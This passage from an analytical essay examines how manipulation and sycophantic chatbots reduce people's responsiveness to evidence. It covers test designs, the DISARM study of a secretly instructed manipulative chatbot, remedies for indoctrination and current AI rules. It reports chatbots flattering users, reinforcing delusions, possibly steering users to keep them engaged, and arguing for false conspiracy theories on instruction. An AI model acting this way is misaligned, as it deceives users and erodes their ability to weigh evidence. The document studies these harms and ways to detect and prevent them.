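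People who think machines can't manipulate would say that this chatbot has no real intention. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) replies that we can look for intention elsewhere, such as in the designers' aims or the product's purpose. If that fails, we can ask whether the harm was foreseeable, as courts do in negligence cases.

A chatbot's designers manipulate users through it when they intend the influence, for instance if a company set out to make lonely users feel that only its chatbot understood them. Harm can be foreseeable without being manipulation. A shopkeeper who leaves a wet floor unmarked is responsible when a customer slips, but he didn't push the customer. Similarly, a company that knows its training rewards flattery may be to blame for a user's delusion even if neither the company nor its chatbot manipulated him.

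Raimondi would probably agree, given her view of the online forums. But the answer makes little difference to the user. A man who has spent a year taking his doubts to a sycophantic chatbot may be as unresponsive to evidence as any of Koresh's followers, whether or not anyone intended it.

Whether a chatbot is following its user or steering him could affect how developers fix the problem. If it only follows him, training it to disagree more often should help. If it has an aim of its own, such as keeping him in the conversation, it might learn to disagree about small things while still protecting the belief that keeps him there. Developers could test for this by watching what happens when a user begins to doubt that belief. A chatbot that only follows should go along with the doubt, whereas one that is steering him should argue against it. The log of the user who brought in articles against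 AI consciousness looks more like steering. But someone who shows a chatbot contrary evidence may be hoping to hear that the evidence is wrong, so the chatbot may have dismissed the articles to please him.

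## Measuring and restoring responsiveness to evidence

A man who has discussed his doubts with a sycophantic chatbot for a year may hold the same opinions as a neighbour who has never used one. To find out whether the chatbot has changed how he handles evidence, researchers would have to give both men some evidence and compare how much their opinions change.

### A test of responsiveness

Researchers could run such a test on the citizen by asking her how likely it is that the leader is corrupt, showing her the pamphlet, and asking again. Dividing her odds afterwards by her odds before gives the likelihood ratio she used. If nobody has manipulated her, she goes from 0.2 to 0.43, so her odds go from 1/4 to 3/4 and her ratio is 3. If her teacher has made her 95% sure that an honest leader would have plotters against him, she goes only from 0.2 to 0.21, and her ratio is about 1.05.

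Logarithms give a fair comparison of the two, because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds and their logarithms therefore add up:

log(1.05) / log(3) ≈ 0.04

She retains only about 4% of the warranted response. She would need more than 20 separate pieces of evidence like this one to change her belief as much as an unmanipulated reader would after one.

To tell whether she has turned against one kind of source or against evidence in general, the researchers need equally strong evidence on the other side as well as the pamphlet. An example is an auditor's report that clears the leader and is three times as likely to appear if he is honest as if he isn't. The table shows four readers who start at 0.2 and see either the pamphlet or the report.

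| Reader | Credence after the pamphlet | Credence after the report | Share of warranted response (pamphlet) | Share of warranted response (report) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not manipulated | 0.43 | 0.08 | 100% | 100% |
| Warned about pamphlets | 0.21 | 0.08 | 4% | 100% |
| Distrusts every source | 0.21 | 0.19 | 4% | 4% |
| Thinks only honest leaders attract accusations | 0.08 | 0.08 | −100% | 100% |

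The researchers would test people before and after the influence, using new materials the second time. They would also need a comparison group who had talked about something unrelated, since people may respond less to a second pamphlet just because they are bored.

This example illustrates how a test might work and is not an established index. The test would be imprecise for any one person, because people usually give ratings in whole points, and moving from 20 to 21 out of 100 is already about 6% of the warranted response. It could hardly distinguish the citizen who is 95% sure of the plot from the one who is certain of it. Researchers could separate them by showing both women the two chess reports and then another pamphlet, which should move only the woman who started out 95% sure.

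A more serious weakness is that the experimenters must know what ratio the evidence warrants. The figure of 3 depends on assuming a 25% chance that an honest leader has plotters against him. If plotters pursue nearly every honest leader, the teacher told the truth and 1.05 is the right ratio. In a laboratory, researchers can avoid this problem by creating the source. For example, participants could watch an adviser who gets the answer right 75% of the time, whichever answer is correct, so that the adviser's word warrants a ratio of 0.75 divided by 0.25, or 3. But people may judge an artificial adviser more sensibly than a pamphlet about a leader they love.

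### Telling better judgement from suspicion

A remedy should make people trust good sources as well as distrust bad ones. Researchers re-examined the prebunking games using signal detection theory, which separates how well a reader tells true headlines from false ones from how suspicious she is of headlines in general. The theory assumes that each headline seems more or less plausible to her, and that she believes any headline whose plausibility passes her cutoff. True headlines seem more plausible on average, but some false ones seem more plausible than some true ones. Her discrimination is the difference in average plausibility between true and false headlines, and her suspicion is how high she sets the cutoff.

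If both sets of impressions follow bell curves with the same spread, then

discrimination = z(share of true headlines she believes) − z(share of false headlines she believes)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Suspicion is the average of the same two z values with the sign reversed, so a higher number means a more suspicious reader. The first two rows of the table use the earlier example of a reader whose training seemed to work.

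| Reader | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Discrimination | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| After training that made her suspicious | 55% | 25% | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| After training that improved her judgement | 70% | 25% | 1.20 | 0.08 |

Both kinds of training cut her belief in false headlines to 25%, so researchers could not have told the two kinds apart by showing her only false headlines.

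### Exposing a chatbot's tactics

The same problem affects *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), an otherwise impressive experiment on protecting people from a manipulative chatbot. In it, 488 American adults rated eight statements from 0 to 100, chose a topic from those they found least convincing, and asked the chatbot for advice. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful conclusion, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority, but used at most one in each reply.

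About half of the participants also had DISARM, an interface that flagged manipulation. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it tagged manipulative replies as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. When a participant clicked on a reply, it highlighted the relevant words, named the tactic and explained the hidden motive the tactic might serve.

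Participants without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's conclusion, while those with it moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. Those with it also thought the advice was more biased and were less willing to act on it. But they rarely confronted the chatbot. They carried on the conversation in 40.5% of their messages, disputed what it said in 28.4%, and questioned its motives in fewer than 5%.

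Trust in AI assistants generally fell in both groups. On a seven-point scale, agreement that assistants are honest about what they are trying to do dropped from 5.03 to 4.52 without DISARM and from 4.83 to 4.26 with it. The groups differed clearly on only one of four questions, whether assistants have users' best interests in mind. Agreement fell from 4.61 to 4.18 with DISARM but hardly changed without it. Smith and colleagues attribute the general loss of trust to meeting a manipulative chatbot. However, they took the second measurement after telling everyone about the hidden instructions, so learning about the deception may have reduced trust as much as the conversation did.

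It is harder to say whether DISARM improved anyone's judgement, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. A notice that made people ignore all advice would have produced the same 78%. The researchers would also have to give some participants an honest chatbot, with and without the interface. If DISARM improved judgement, the participants using it would still listen to the honest chatbot, at least if the interface hadn't wrongly flagged it as manipulative.

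False accusations would be common outside the laboratory. DISARM took its tags from the chatbot's own plans, which no company trying to hide manipulation would supply. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately, and a language model agreed with them barely more than chance.

Even a much better detector would give mostly false warnings if manipulation were rare enough. Suppose 10 conversations in 1,000 are manipulative, and a detector flags 8 of them along with 10% of the honest ones. Users would see 107 warnings, 99 of them false, and anyone who believed them all would reject far more good advice than bad.

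### Adding evidence, and why it can fail

When someone has merely hidden evidence from a person, supplying it helps only if she pays attention to it. Most of the Beijing students ignored foreign news until they could earn money by reading it. Once people do consider new evidence, they often revise their beliefs, as many believers in conspiracy theories did when they discussed theirs with a chatbot.

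Raimondi warns that the same remedy can backfire on people whose pattern of response turns new evidence into support for what they already believe. Thomas Kelly explains ordinary polarisation by the extra work people put into finding faults in unwelcome evidence, but a cult member needs little effort, because she can often use a stock reply that her leader gave her. She may even reject evidence that is consistent with all her beliefs, because her leader wouldn't want her to have it.

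Raimondi suggests two ways around the pattern. One is to appeal to the follower's feelings, by making her uneasy about whether somebody indoctrinated her. A religious believer may tell herself that doubt is God's way of testing her, but she may go on feeling it. Raimondi hopes the doubt will eventually lead her to re-examine her beliefs.

The other approach is to make the follower aware of how she forms her beliefs, by asking "What could make you change your mind?" *before* showing her any evidence. She might realise that nothing could, which should worry her if she thinks her beliefs rest on facts. Or she might say that she would change her mind if the leader turned out to have an interest in what she believes, and then notice that he does. Raimondi accepts that a careful manipulator could have prepared her for the question.

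Raimondi supports these proposals with arguments, not experiments. The first seems riskier, because an anxious person may go straight to the leader for reassurance. The second would also be useful to researchers. If the citizen says that genuine-looking bank records would raise her confidence to 0.7, but she stays at 0.2 when she sees them, researchers can tell that she has fallen short of her own standard without deciding what ratio was warranted. Her answer is just as useful to a manipulator, like the chatbot that invented a forger.

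Raimondi's argument against adding evidence is convincing in the case of the sister who turned every accusation into praise, but it is too strong as a general rule. The chess reports would help the citizen who is 95% sure of the plot, because they bear on the belief that makes her dismiss pamphlets.

### Discovering that one was indoctrinated

A person can also learn something that applies to all the beliefs she got from a certain source. DiPaolo and Simpson give the example of Ernest, a minister in New York in the 1880s who preaches against votes for women. His aunt tells him that he holds this view only because of his upbringing. DiPaolo and Simpson argue that if her remark only reminded Ernest that other people disagree with him, he would probably feel that he had already taken this into account. But it can also direct his attention to how his teachers taught him, which he may never have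 examined.

They list five signs of indoctrination: teachers discourage critical questions, treat belief as a matter of loyalty, discredit opponents in advance, attach pride to belief and shame to doubt, or repeat a claim far more often than learning it requires. Ernest might recognise several, since his seminary teachers scolded him for admiring a feminist book.

DiPaolo and Simpson think he should then lower his confidence, because indoctrination produces more false beliefs than true ones. Even a devout Christian should agree, they argue, since she thinks that most people who have been indoctrinated, into rival religions or into atheism, believe falsehoods. They compare him to a reader who believes a headline and then learns that it came from a satirical newspaper. She should conclude that the story is probably false, not merely that she has no evidence for it.

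DiPaolo and Simpson's comparison of indoctrination to satire overstates their case. Suppose ten communities with equal numbers of children each teach a different doctrine, and exactly one doctrine is true. Nine children in ten then believe something false. A girl who learns this should lower her credence in her own doctrine to 0.1, the credence she would have had if nobody had taught her any doctrine and she had considered all ten equally likely. Her upbringing is therefore no evidence for or against the doctrine. A satirist chooses stories because they are false, so a story's appearance in satire is evidence against it. DiPaolo and Simpson reply to a similar worry that even if indoctrination were merely unreliable, people who discovered it should still become less confident, though not by as much.

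Their argument doesn't lead to doubting everything. Ernest needs a positive reason to suspect indoctrination before he revises a belief, and nobody indoctrinated him into believing that it rained yesterday. But a manipulator can use the same challenge. A regime might tell its citizens that foreigners criticise the leader only because foreign newspapers taught them to, which gives citizens another reason to ignore these critics.

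### Starting again

Nguyen proposes a more drastic remedy for people raised in an echo chamber. He imagines a teenager who eagerly investigates new sources but judges each one by what her family taught her about whom to trust. If she reconsiders her beliefs one at a time, the others will lead her back to where she began. Nguyen thinks she would have to suspend all her beliefs at once, including those about who is reliable, and start over, a process he calls a "social epistemic reboot". Descartes had a similar plan, but he wanted to rely on nobody and accept only what was certain. Nguyen's teenager would initially give every source some trust, then withdraw it from those that proved unreliable.

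The reboot could help the citizen who is certain of the plot, because evidence cannot change her mind and she can recover only if she gets a new starting credence. But starting afresh is dangerous when many sources are bad. In the town with four honest newspapers and sixteen fakes, a person who trusted all twenty equally would have little idea what to believe.

Nguyen doubts that most people could manage a reboot, or would see any reason to try, since an echo chamber already explains everything they hear. His hopeful example is Derek Black, whose neo-Nazi father groomed him to lead the movement. When Black went to college, almost everyone shunned him, but Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student, invited him to Shabbat dinners and slowly gained his trust. Black later left the movement and spent years rebuilding his view of the world. One case can't show how often kindness works, but this one fits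 Nguyen's diagnosis, because Black had heard plenty of arguments against racism and left only after he came to trust someone outside the movement.

### Finding common assumptions first

How people regard a speaker can matter as much as what he says. In *Can arguments change minds?*, Dutilh Novaes (2023) notes extensive evidence that arguments are not very effective at changing minds, and thinks we have to consider the setting in which people exchange them as well as their content and quality. Cardiff University's *In persuasion, ignore style at your peril* recommends choosing sources that the other person already trusts.

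Freeborn offers a model of why this might help. Suppose two friends disagree about whether the leader is corrupt, mainly because they disagree about whether the newspaper that accused him is honest. Both think the probability of corruption is 0.8 if the newspaper is honest and 0.2 if it isn't. One friend's credence that the newspaper is honest is 0.8, and the other's is 0.2. The newspaper then wins a libel case, which is three times as likely if it is honest as if it isn't.

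| The sceptical friend's credence in the newspaper before the verdict | Her credence in corruption after it | Her trusting friend's credence in corruption after it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

If the trusting friend first persuades her that the newspaper is fairly reliable, as in the second row, the same verdict leaves them much closer together. Their gap over corruption is always 0.6 times their remaining gap over the newspaper, because the probability of corruption differs by 0.6 depending on whether the newspaper is honest.

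Narrowing the gap over such an assumption doesn't always make the disagreement that depends on it narrow in proportion, although Freeborn claims that it must. In the table, halving the gap over the newspaper cuts the final disagreement by about two thirds. If both friends changed their starting views, the final gap could even grow.

The model also doesn't explain why shared evidence can make people's beliefs diverge. Freeborn's motivating case is the 2018 US Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford testified against Brett Kavanaugh, then a Supreme Court nominee. The share of the public unsure whom to believe fell from 42% before the hearing to 22% afterwards, when about three quarters of Democrats believed her and about three quarters of Republicans believed him. In the small model, both friends' beliefs always move in the same direction, so it can't produce that split on its own.

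Freeborn tested the idea on the 3,051 online debates mentioned earlier, in which people publicly marked the replies that changed their minds. Language models sorted the replies into ten strategies. The table gives each strategy's coefficient in a statistical model, where a positive number means the strategy was associated with more changes of mind.

| Strategy | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceding or compromising | +0.86 |
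| Showing empathy | +0.39 |
| Establishing credibility | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Giving logic and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions | −0.37 |
| Deflecting | −0.48 |

In one online debate, someone argued that a well-paid but unpleasant job is better than an enjoyable one with low pay. One writer began by criticising his reasoning and failed to persuade him. The writer who succeeded agreed that money matters up to a point, then said that beyond a comfortable income, enjoying one's work matters more. This writer conceded little, and the original poster could accept the rest of the argument without first admitting that he was foolish.

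These results fit the model, but people who concede may also write longer or more careful replies, and people may change their minds more easily on some topics. Freeborn did not control for either. The negative result for logic and evidence is particularly uncertain, because the label may cover replies that mention evidence without using it well. *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (2018), an earlier study of the same forum, found that concessions did not increase persuasion, so the main pattern also needs confirmation.

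A concession can also help a manipulator. A cult recruiter might agree that newspapers sometimes lie, then use that agreement to discredit every newspaper. The listener would feel understood and respond to less evidence than before.

### Laws and developers' rules

Rules for AI could prevent some of this damage, depending on what they count as harm. Suppose a chatbot spends six months convincing a man that he can't trust doctors. Nearly everything it tells him is true, and he hasn't acted on it yet because he hasn't been ill. He has become less responsive to medical evidence, but there is little false content to remove and no harmful act to point to.

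Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This comes close to protecting responsiveness, and it covers systems that say nothing false. But the ban applies only if the technique also leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The man has made no such decision, so the ban would fit his case much better once he had refused treatment, when it might be too late for him.

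The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to assess their most capable models for several serious risks, including harmful manipulation. The code covers the distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour, so an assessment doesn't have to wait until someone acts on a distorted belief. However, it focuses on the targeting of large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, so inducing distrust of doctors in a million users could count, but doing so in one ordinary user probably would not.

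Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The threshold covers changes in belief, which are different from a loss of responsiveness to evidence. Evaluators who asked the forewarned citizen only for her opinion of the leader would find nothing wrong, because the damage appears only when she reads a pamphlet.

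OpenAI and Anthropic publish norms for how their models should behave in ordinary conversations, so these norms are more relevant to the man and his doctors. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to steer users towards an agenda of their own through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis, which covers misleading people with true statements. It also tells them not to be sycophantic. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability under its Preparedness Framework and left it to the Model Spec and its usage policies.

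The version of Claude's constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 comes closest to covering responsiveness itself. Under it, Claude should influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Claude should also protect users' ability to reason for themselves and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. A chatbot that followed this guidance would not try to make the man disregard what his doctors tell him, even if every sentence it used was true.

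These norms depend on the company that wrote them, and a model may not follow them. In the conspiracy experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always argued for false theories when researchers told it to, and in Anthropic's own study of Claude conversations, it endorsed some users' delusions. Users also can't easily tell when a chatbot has broken such a norm, because someone who has learned to dismiss his doctors will feel better informed.
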